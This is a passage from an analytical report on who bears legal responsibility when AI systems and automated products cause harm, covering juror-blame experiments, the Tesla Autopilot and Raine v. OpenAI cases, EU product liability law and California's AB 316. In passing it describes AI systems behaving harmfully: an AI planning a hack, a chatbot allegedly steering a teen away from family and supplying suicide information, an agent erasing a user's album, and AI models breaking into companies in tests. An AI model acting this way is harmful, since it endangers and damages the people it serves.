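In the fifth study, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's causality rating fell to 25, half his rating in the second study, although he had made the same request. The Shapley value had a similar weakness in the heater case, where describing one inadequate heating system as two decisions increased the builder's share. Part of the drop in the user's rating may be due to the participants, who were a separate group and about eight years older on average.

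Participants' causality ratings also didn't match how much difference they thought each party had made. In the story where the user ordered the hack and the developer had ignored its test result, they put the likelihood of the losses at 59 out of 100 without the user and only 29 without the developer. They therefore thought the developer had made more difference, but they rated the user at least as highly as a cause. They also didn't divide a fixed total of causality among the parties. In the other story with a developer, the three causality ratings add up to 193.

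Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when the AI acted on its own. But Matthias claimed that nobody could fairly be blamed, and people can blame somebody unfairly. Also, in both stories that included a developer, the developer had done something wrong, so there was no gap for participants to find. A better test would describe a developer that had done everything anyone could ask of it.

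Judgments like these can affect real cases, since jurors bring them to court and politicians respond to them. But the judgments can't settle who ought to be blamed, and Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explanatory, not normative. Many participants blamed the AI heavily, while Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can't be morally responsible for anything, and a larger survey would not resolve that disagreement.

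Companies may also be able to influence whom people blame. Lima and colleagues argue that an AI system that gives reasons for its decisions can seem more deserving of blame, which draws attention away from its developer. They worry that designers could exploit this. If public opinion determined who ought to be blamed, a developer could reduce its own responsibility by designing its product to give explanations and apologies.

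## How do courts divide responsibility between a product and its conditions of use?

A jury has to return a verdict even if nobody can say how much each cause contributed to an accident. American courts avoid this problem by asking what duty a manufacturer owed to the people its product might hurt, and whether it met that duty. In the 1960s, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a carmaker's duty included considering crashes when designing a car.

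### Must a maker design a car to crash?

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit rejected, by two judges to one, a claim that General Motors should have designed a car to protect its driver better in a collision. Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left, and the side collapsed and killed him. His estate sued because General Motors had built the car on an X-shaped frame with no steel rails along the sides. The majority accepted that the company could foresee collisions, but held that colliding was not part of a car's intended purpose. They noted that the company also knew people sometimes drove cars into water, and nobody suggested that it had to fit pontoons. They said the legislature could require cars that were safe to crash in if the public wanted them.

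The third judge, Roger Kiley, thought carmakers owed buyers reasonable protection against accidents that the maker could foresee and a careful driver could not avoid. He pointed out that General Motors had advertised the steel side rails of its 1959 Oldsmobile as protection against side impacts.

Two years later, the Eighth Circuit came close to adopting Kiley's view in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on collision in a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair had driven the steering shaft into Erling Larsen's head. He claimed that the shaft had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. The court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. It held that a company that knows this can't say it doesn't intend its cars to be in accidents, and must consider the environment in which people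 will use them.

After *Larsen*, a carmaker had to design for collisions, even though they came from outside the car. The court required only reasonable care, given the technology of the time, and agreed that carmakers did not have to build an accident-proof car or one that floats. It assumed that the Corvair was badly designed in order to decide whether Larsen's claim could go ahead, but did not rule on the design itself. Most American courts later followed *Larsen*, and the Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* in 1977.

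*Larsen* supports step 4 of the argument, that blaming the environment does not by itself clear the designer. The decision does not rely on step 3, and the court even assumed that a jury could separate the design's effect from the collision's. It limited the manufacturer's liability to the injury beyond what the same collision would probably have caused in a well-designed car. Suppose Larsen's injuries cost $200,000, but he would have broken an arm even in a well-designed car, at a cost of $20,000. General Motors would then owe $180,000. The company objected that such amounts are hard to assess. The court replied that this was no reason to leave an injured person with nothing, and that juries already made similar estimates when the government took part of somebody's land.

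This calculation measures how much difference a cause made. The maker's duty sets the baseline for comparison, as the building code did for the heater. The calculation is harder when the harm is *indivisible*, meaning that there is no reasonable way to assign parts of it to different causes. Death is the usual example. If side rails would have saved Evans, then the frame and the driver who hit him each made the difference between life and death.

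When neither side can prove how much of a harm came from the product and how much from its conditions of use, a rule about the burden of proof can determine who loses. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an injured person must first show that the defect was a substantial factor in increasing the harm. If the evidence doesn't show how much harm the defect added, the maker is liable for all of the harm. Not every state follows this rule. Where it applies, the uncertainty helps the injured person, though the facts about causation would be the same under the opposite rule.

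### Misuse and intervening causes

*Foreseeable misuse* is use that the maker did not intend but should have expected, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Courts have disagreed about how much a maker should expect. In 1963, a federal court in Texas held that Chrysler owed nothing to a child who had ridden a bicycle into the sharp fins of a parked 1957 Dodge. A decade later, the court in *Green v. Volkswagen of America, Inc.* cited *Larsen* and found it foreseeable that people would park a Volkswagen bus where children were playing.

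But a maker doesn't have to prevent everything it can foresee. Every carmaker knows that some people will drive much too fast. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, decided while *Evans* was still in force, the Seventh Circuit held that General Motors had no duty to keep quiet about its cars' reserve power in case a "wantonly negligent driver" misused it. Following *Larsen* would not automatically change that result, because a court would still have to ask whether General Motors had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

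An *intervening cause* is something that happens after the maker's mistake and helps cause the harm. It usually relieves the maker of liability only if it was unforeseeable, and lawyers then call it a *superseding* cause. The Eighth Circuit described two cases in which the defendant stayed liable. In one, the manufacturer had put a drain valve underneath a bus without protection. Rocks left on the road by a storm knocked the valve open, and the brakes failed. The injured person won even though somebody had also badly overloaded the bus. In the other, a company's trucks were designed so that drivers couldn't give hand signals with the door closed. The design did no harm until another person was careless too, but the court held that this didn't excuse the company. As with the cold night and the small heater, the harm in each case came from a combination of causes, but the courts could find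 fault with the design without dividing the harm among them.

### One crash, two payments

Once a court has found several parties liable, it still has to decide how much each will pay. Under *comparative fault*, a jury gives each party a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100. If the injured person was careless too, the court reduces their damages by their own percentage. (In some states, a claimant who was more than half to blame gets nothing.)

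How much each wrongdoer must pay depends on the liability rule as well as its percentage of fault. Under *several liability*, each pays only its own percentage of the loss. Under *joint and several liability*, each is liable to the injured person for the whole loss and can then try to recover money from the others. Suppose a crash costs a pedestrian $1 million. A jury finds the driver 70 per cent at fault and the carmaker 30 per cent, but the driver has only $100,000.

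| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pays | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Carmaker pays | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Pedestrian receives | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The carmaker pays three times as much under joint and several liability as under several liability, although the jury's findings are identical. Joint and several liability makes the carmaker, which was partly to blame, cover the $600,000 that the driver can't pay, instead of leaving that loss with the pedestrian, who wasn't to blame.

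### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. Autopilot would go no faster than 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

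The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour. He also said he had known that stopping at the sign was his job, but he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

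Tesla had evidence that McGee misused Autopilot. In the three months he had owned the car, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and start using Autopilot again. Autopilot had already locked him out once on the journey that ended in the crash. The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and roads with limited access, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere.

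Engineers call the conditions a driving system is built to handle its *operational design domain*, which is close to what this report calls an operating range. Card Sound Road was outside the domain of Tesla's system. ATR's pilots could not reliably tell when they had left the certified range, but Tesla's car evidently detected what kind of road it was on, since it applied the 45 mph limit there. The manual's warning is therefore a weaker defence for Tesla.

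The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have changed the design in three ways and warned drivers better. Tesla responded to each proposed design change in a motion after the trial (Tesla, 2025). The motion argues the company's side, and the tests it cites are the company's own.

| Proposed change | The plaintiffs' case | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Block Autopilot on unsuitable roads | McGee could not have relied on it there | He knew the road and would have driven recklessly in any car |
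| Monitor the driver with a camera | Checking for hands on the wheel did not keep him attentive | A camera would not have stopped a reckless driver from reaching for his phone |
| Warn or brake for objects outside the lane | The car had detected the Tahoe | No car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash, and braking for objects outside the lane could cause other accidents |

The first two answers are partly persuasive. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee's phone might have distracted him even in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. But one of the experts, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had let himself look down because he trusted the car to cope. If she was right, Autopilot helped to cause the carelessness that Tesla blamed for the crash. Nobody could test what McGee would have done in a car without Autopilot, so the jury had to judge.

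Tesla also said it had given McGee five warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. The pre-trial order records only one alert in the last 66 seconds, a visual one 1.65 seconds before the impact. If both accounts are right, at least four of the five warnings came more than a minute before the crash.

### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was outside the car, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion*. On 1 August 2025, the jury found the driver, McGee, 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash, hit with $243M in damages* reports that the jurors faulted Tesla's technology for enabling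 McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

The jury put the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's 33 per cent share of the $129 million total is about $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* notes that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant. The jury still assigned him a share of the blame, and Tesla did not have to pay that share. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed up to three times as much in compensation, less whatever McGee had paid.

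The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. Tesla argues that Florida law caps these at three times the compensation it owes after the reduction for McGee's fault, or about $128 million. On that reading, Tesla's percentage of responsibility determines both the compensation it owes and the cap on punitive damages. If the jury had found Tesla 52 per cent responsible instead of 33, the whole $200 million would have been within the cap.

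On 29 August 2025, Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause, and that even if Tesla bore some fault, McGee's percentage should have been much closer to 100. It also complained that the plaintiffs had distracted the jury with remarks by its chief executive, Elon Musk, which McGee had never heard. Bloom refused, in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

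Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court in July 2026 that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, since a carmaker could respond to the verdict by improving its driver monitoring or by leaving out driver assistance.

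In their brief, the plaintiffs argue that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). As of early December 2026, the Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled.

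### What does 33 per cent measure?

The 33 per cent is hard to read as Tesla's share of the cause. Everybody agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash or at least made it less severe. If the plaintiffs were also right that a better car would have prevented it, the crash needed both McGee's inattention and the defects. The Shapley value then gives each of them 50 per cent, and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a score of 1. If Tesla was right that no feasible design would have helped, its share is zero on both measures. None of these calculations produces 33 per cent, and Sober's objection to dividing Jane's height also applies here.

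The figure makes more sense as a comparison of how badly each party behaved. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* tells juries to consider the nature of each party's conduct, including its awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection to the harm. McGee was speeding and not looking at the road. Tesla had let people use Autopilot where its own manual told them not to, and had recorded McGee's misuse but done little to restrict him. A jury could reasonably find McGee's conduct worse than Tesla's without thinking it contributed twice as much to the crash.

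Even this comparison has no common measure. The plaintiffs brought their design claim under strict liability, which, as Tesla points out, depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the company behaved unreasonably. The jury therefore had to weigh a driver's carelessness against a flaw in a car. The two failings also differ in scale, since McGee endangered the people near one junction on one evening, while Tesla's choices affected everyone who drove or encountered one of its cars.

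Defenders of percentages can reply that people make judgments like this all the time. A judge who sentences one burglar to three years in prison and another to six can give reasons for the difference without claiming to have measured their guilt. The jurors in *Benavides* heard evidence from both sides, and the trial judge could have ordered a new trial if their figures went clearly against it. The alternatives also look worse. If the court had to name a single responsible party, it would either ignore McGee's recklessness or free Tesla of all liability. Calabresi's cheapest-avoider rule would require the court to know the cost of each precaution, which may be no easier to establish than shares of responsibility.

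The main objection to dividing responsibility by percentage is that the result favours whichever side gets the jury to adopt its alternatives for comparison. Tesla compared McGee with an attentive driver and its car with the best cars on sale in 2019, which makes McGee look terrible and Tesla look fine. The plaintiffs compared the car with one that had three further safety features, and Tesla says no car on the market had them all. The percentages also depend on which parties are listed. Most of Card Sound Road had no lighting, so a lawyer might have asked the jury to assign a percentage to whoever ran the road. Because the total has to be 100, any share assigned to the road's operator would have come from McGee's or Tesla's. Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that jurors may well be open to this kind of influence.

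Florida law partly limits which alternatives jurors can consider. They must judge a design by the technology available when the maker built the product, and one of the state's tests asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. These rules exclude a comparison with a car from 2025, but leave room to argue over whether a feature that engineers could have added in 2019, but few had, was a reasonable alternative. The objection therefore weakens any claim that 33 percent is the correct figure more than it weakens the finding that Tesla bore some of the fault. Another jury might have said 20 or 45 percent, and it would be hard to show that either was wrong.

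### Raine v. OpenAI

Courts are now hearing similar arguments about chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The case is still pending, and the claims in both sides' pleadings are unproven.

Adam's parents allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later came to confide in it. They say the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. They claim that the product was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards.

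In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product, including unauthorised or unforeseeable use. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited people from asking about self-harm or evading the safeguards. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The parents' complaint counters the point about evasion by alleging that ChatGPT itself told Adam it could discuss suicide if he wanted the information for a story.

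In California, misuse completely defeats a claim against a product's maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury may still count it as the user's fault and reduce the damages by a percentage. OpenAI could therefore fail to defeat a claim by pleading misuse but still have the damages reduced.

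The first will be difficult because a company that offers a conversational product to the public can expect some users to be teenagers and some to be in despair, and OpenAI's terms and safeguards show that it had considered both. In August 2025 it said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That limits the product's operating range, and a distressed user has no obvious way to tell when he has reached the limit. Like Tesla's manual, OpenAI's terms prohibited a use that the product still allowed.

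The parents also face a problem proving causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause that relieves others of liability, though with exceptions, and OpenAI will argue that Adam was already at risk. A jury in *Raine* would have to decide what a boy in distress would have done if a chatbot had answered him differently, whereas both sides in *Benavides* agreed on what the driver had done and what would have happened if he had looked up.

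## What do AI laws require of makers, deployers and users?

The court in *Raine* will have to apply rules that judges developed for cars and machinery. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since written rules for AI, which differ in how much of a system's environment its maker must answer for. An invented case helps compare them.

Suppose a company in Europe stores photographs for families. It rents an AI agent from a developer, offers it to customers under its own name, and connects it to a file-management tool from a small software firm. The tool is unsafe because its delete command is immediate and irreversible. A customer asks the agent to remove duplicate pictures. The agent selects her whole album by mistake, and the tool erases it. She pays a specialist €3,000 to recover the pictures from old phones and discs.

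### What counts as a defect?

Her claim would fall under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability law of 1985. Manufacturers have to pay for harm that defective products do to people, even if nobody was careless. The directive covers products that first reach the market, or first come into commercial use, after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.)

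The directive treats software as a product. The adopted version, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), opens with *recitals*, paragraphs that explain the rules and help courts interpret them. According to the recitals, software includes AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or a company's servers, and their developers count as manufacturers.

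A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider much of the product's environment to decide this.

| Part of the environment | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Use the maker did not intend | Matters if it was reasonably foreseeable, such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children |
| Other products connected to this one | Matter if the maker could reasonably foresee their effect |
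| What the product learns after sale | Matters, because people may expect a design that prevents hazardous behaviour |
| Loss of the internet connection | The maker does not answer for the outage, but a product that becomes unsafe without a connection may be defective |
| An attacker who exploits a weakness | The weakness may itself be a defect |

Internet outages are treated as part of the environment, but what the product does during an outage is treated as part of its design. If a court applied the same distinction to the crewless ship described earlier, the ship's maker would not answer for the lost link to shore but might answer for what the ship did next.

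Warnings count as part of how a company presents its product, but they can't make a defective product safe. A company therefore can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning like the one in Tesla's manual would probably be a weak defence in Europe.

In the album case, the tool is probably defective, since most people expect some protection against permanently deleting everything by accident. The agent is harder to judge. Its developer could foresee that customers would connect it to tools that delete files, so a court might hold that the agent should get confirmation before doing anything irreversible. The developer could reply that an agent can't always identify irreversible commands.

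The customer can recover the €3,000 because the directive covers the cost of restoring destroyed private data. She would get nothing for the data if she had also used the photographs for work, even occasionally. If somebody had leaked the album instead of destroying it, she would need to rely on data protection law. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped the companies that AI models broke into during the tests of 2026.

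### Who counts as the maker?

The customer may never have heard of the developer or the software firm, but the photo company also counts as a manufacturer because it put its own name on the assistant. A manufacturer is liable for any defective component it built in or agreed to, so the photo company is liable for the tool as well as the agent. The software firm is also liable for the tool, as its manufacturer.

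The developer did not choose the tool. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. So the tool is not the developer's component, and the developer answers only for how well its agent handles tools of that kind. This would change if the developer had presented the tool as part of its own product. In the recitals' example, a manufacturer that advertises a smart television as including a video application is liable for a defect in the application, even if the buyer has to download it from another company.

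A deployer that doesn't put its own name on a product can still become its manufacturer by making a *substantial modification* and supplying the changed product. Unless product safety law sets a different test, the change must meet two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Giving a chat assistant the power to delete files might meet both. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on a company's own data might also count.

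The first condition gives developers an odd incentive to mention fewer uses in their risk assessments, because they can then more easily argue that a deployer's change was substantial and made the deployer the manufacturer. The definition of a defect limits this tactic, since a product may be defective because its maker ignored a use it should have foreseen.

The EU's AI Act of 2024, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, transfers duties in a similar way. Its most detailed duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. They fall mainly on the *provider*, which is usually the developer. Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

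- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, unless a contract allocates the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider must then supply the information and technical access the new provider needs, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An assistant that tidies photographs is not high-risk, so Article 25 would not affect the photo company. If the company used the same agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

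Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions that state the intended purpose and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes misuse that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. People who use AI privately do not have these deployer duties.

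The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Proof when the customer cannot see inside

The customer knows that her album is gone, but she can't tell whether the agent chose the wrong files or the tool misread its request. Under the directive, she still has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But if she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as a log of the agent's commands. If a company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that its product was defective.

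The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

A further presumption is meant for complex technology. It applies if the claimant can show that the defect or the causal link is likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving it, even after the companies have disclosed their evidence. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the proof difficult. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

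These rules address the problem of observation, which is that an outsider often can't tell what a mechanism did. They don't help anyone divide the harm between the agent and the tool. Like the American rule about harm that nobody can apportion, they determine who loses when there isn't enough evidence to decide.

The presumptions apply only to claims about defective products. If the customer had used her photographs for work, she would have to sue for carelessness under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for such cases. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims based on fault, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. National rules on proving carelessness therefore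 still vary.

### Defects that appear after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This works well for a ladder that rusts in somebody's garden. But a company can change software long after selling it, so the directive removes the defence where the defect comes from any of these:

- software, including updates
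- a connected digital service
- the lack of an update needed for safety
- a substantial modification.

The cause has to be within the manufacturer's control, which generally lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it at any time, so it will rarely be able to use this defence. The German government's reason, given in the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is that a manufacturer that keeps control through updates and online services can still prevent defects. The manufacturer isn't liable for a missing safety update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

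Manufacturers also have a *development risk defence*. It protects a company that can prove that, while it controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anybody to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew, so the defence no longer applies once somebody publishes research on the fault.

It is unclear how much this defence will protect AI developers. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Much may depend on how a court describes the defect. The developer will prefer to describe it as a peculiar tendency to mistake one customer's album for duplicates, which perhaps nobody could have discovered. The customer will prefer to say that the agent deletes files without checking,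 which anyone who knew that agents make mistakes could have found.

### Several causes, one payment

If a hacker had exploited a security flaw in the tool to erase the album, the tool's maker would owe the customer just as much as if the flaw alone had done the damage. Under the directive, a third party's part in causing the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. In the Florida case against Tesla, by contrast, the jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible, so Tesla owed only about $42.6 million of the victims' $129 million in compensation. A court applying the European rule would not have made that reduction if it had found the car defective.

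Liability is joint and several, so the customer can claim the whole sum from any company that is liable. A company also can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to her. But a court may reduce her compensation if she was careless herself, for instance by not installing an update that would have prevented the damage. (The photo company might say the same about her failure to keep backups, though the recitals do not mention this.)

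The customer can therefore get her €3,000 without anyone working out how much each company contributed to the harm. The photo company would probably pay first, since she knows its name, and could then try to recover some of the money from the others under national law. The directive leaves the division of responsibility to that later dispute between the businesses.

The directive also lets small software firms avoid that dispute. If the tool's maker was a small enterprise when it put the tool on the market, and the photo company had agreed by contract not to claim against it, the photo company would bear that part of the loss itself. The photo company would also bear it if the tool were free, open-source software that volunteers had written outside any commercial activity, because the directive does not apply to the volunteers but makes a company liable for such software once the company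 builds it into a commercial product.

### From the directive to national law

All of this depends on national laws, because this EU directive does not apply directly. The 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt their own versions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress. Germany, one of the twelve, published its new law on 27 October. A customer in a state that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older rules, at least for a while.

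The directive generally forbids states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules, but allows some exceptions. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that Finland's draft had no development risk defence, while most of the other states they compared had kept it. A developer whose product had an undiscoverable defect might therefore have to pay in Finland but not in Germany. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier for claimants to use. It also says that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

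In Germany the argument was mostly about disclosure. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in April, the chambers of industry and commerce wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. The federation of consumer organisations wanted a right to information before a case reaches court, and objected that the draft gave claimants no right to evidence from third parties. Parliament gave each side part of what it wanted. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order companies outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence, and to appoint an expert to examine whether material such as source code or training data needs to stay secret. A customer who had sued only the photo company could therefore ask the court to order the developer to produce its logs.

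### Blaming the AI itself

A company may blame harm on the AI system itself rather than on the system's surroundings. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by a bill called AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

A Canadian case is the clearest example of such a plea. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. He bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied, and learned that the airline did not accept applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

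In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Press reports later attributed the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

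Rivers held Air Canada liable because it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, not merely because it owned the chatbot. The airline might have had a defence in its contract terms, but it never produced them. The decision is a modest precedent, since it came from a small-claims tribunal, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called its analysis rather superficial. The decision also did not consider whether whoever built the chatbot should have paid.

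California's lawmakers had this case in mind. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) cites it as an attempt to use the defence, but notes that there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with it. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about what they could have foreseen. The bill as first introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), contained only a definition of AI and the ban on the defence. An amendment in September 2025 clarified that a defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, use any other defence, and argue that somebody else was at fault.

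AB 316 prevents a company from blaming an AI system as though nobody were responsible for it, but the company can still blame the environment, which is the excuse this inquiry began with. If the album had disappeared in California, the developer could not argue in its defence that its agent had decided on its own to select every picture. It could argue that the photo company had connected the agent to a dangerous tool, and the photo company could argue that the developer had sold it a carelessly designed agent.

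The barred defence can also be hard to distinguish from a permitted one. A developer can no longer argue that "the agent did this on its own", but it can still argue, at least against a claim of carelessness, that "we tested the agent on 10,000 albums and had no reason to expect this". The second defence is better because it concerns the developer's conduct, which a court can examine. A developer that had done no testing could no longer rely on the agent's autonomy instead.

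### Who pays for the album?

The next table assumes that the photographs were entirely private, and applies each rule as though it governed the case.

| Rule | Who would pay the €3,000 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | The photo company and the tool's maker, and perhaps the developer | Each is liable for the whole sum if its own product was defective |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | It sets duties that regulators enforce and does not award compensation |
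| AI Liability Directive | Nobody | It never became law, and would only have made carelessness easier to prove |
| California law with AB 316 | Any company that was careless | The customer has to prove carelessness, and each company may blame the others but not the agent |
| The reasoning in *Moffatt* | The photo company | The assistant was part of its service, if it failed to take reasonable care over it |

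The photo company is listed in every row of the table where somebody pays. It chose the tool, put its name on the assistant and dealt with the customer. The developer's liability varies much more. The developer might pay the whole sum in Germany, part of it in California, and nothing if a court followed *Moffatt* and considered only the company that ran the website.

The results depend on the kind of loss. Moffatt could not have used the EU directive, because he lost only money and the directive does not count purely financial loss as damage.

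### The objection that makers cannot foresee every use

Companies object that they can't foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose product. The objection is stronger for an AI agent than for most machines. A carmaker knows roughly what a road is like, but an agent's developer may sell it to thousands of deployers, each with its own instructions and tools. Some of those tools won't exist yet when the agent goes on sale. Strict rules also cost money. At the German hearing, Julian Kulaga of the chambers of industry and commerce argued that the draft law went further than the EU required, and warned that the new rules could make products more expensive and harm Germany as a place to do business.

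One reply is that the rules don't require anyone to foresee every use. The European test covers *reasonably* foreseeable use, and a product does not become defective merely because somebody later sells a better one. A developer may never have heard of the photo company's tool, but it surely knows that some tools delete files. It can prepare for all of them by making the agent ask before deleting anything.

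This reply does not help a developer that had no practical means of finding its product's defect. Without a development risk defence, it would have to pay although it did nothing wrong. According to the recitals, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. A developer can spread an unforeseeable loss over all its customers through its prices or insurance, whereas the owner of the album would have to bear it alone. This justifies making the developer pay but not blaming it.

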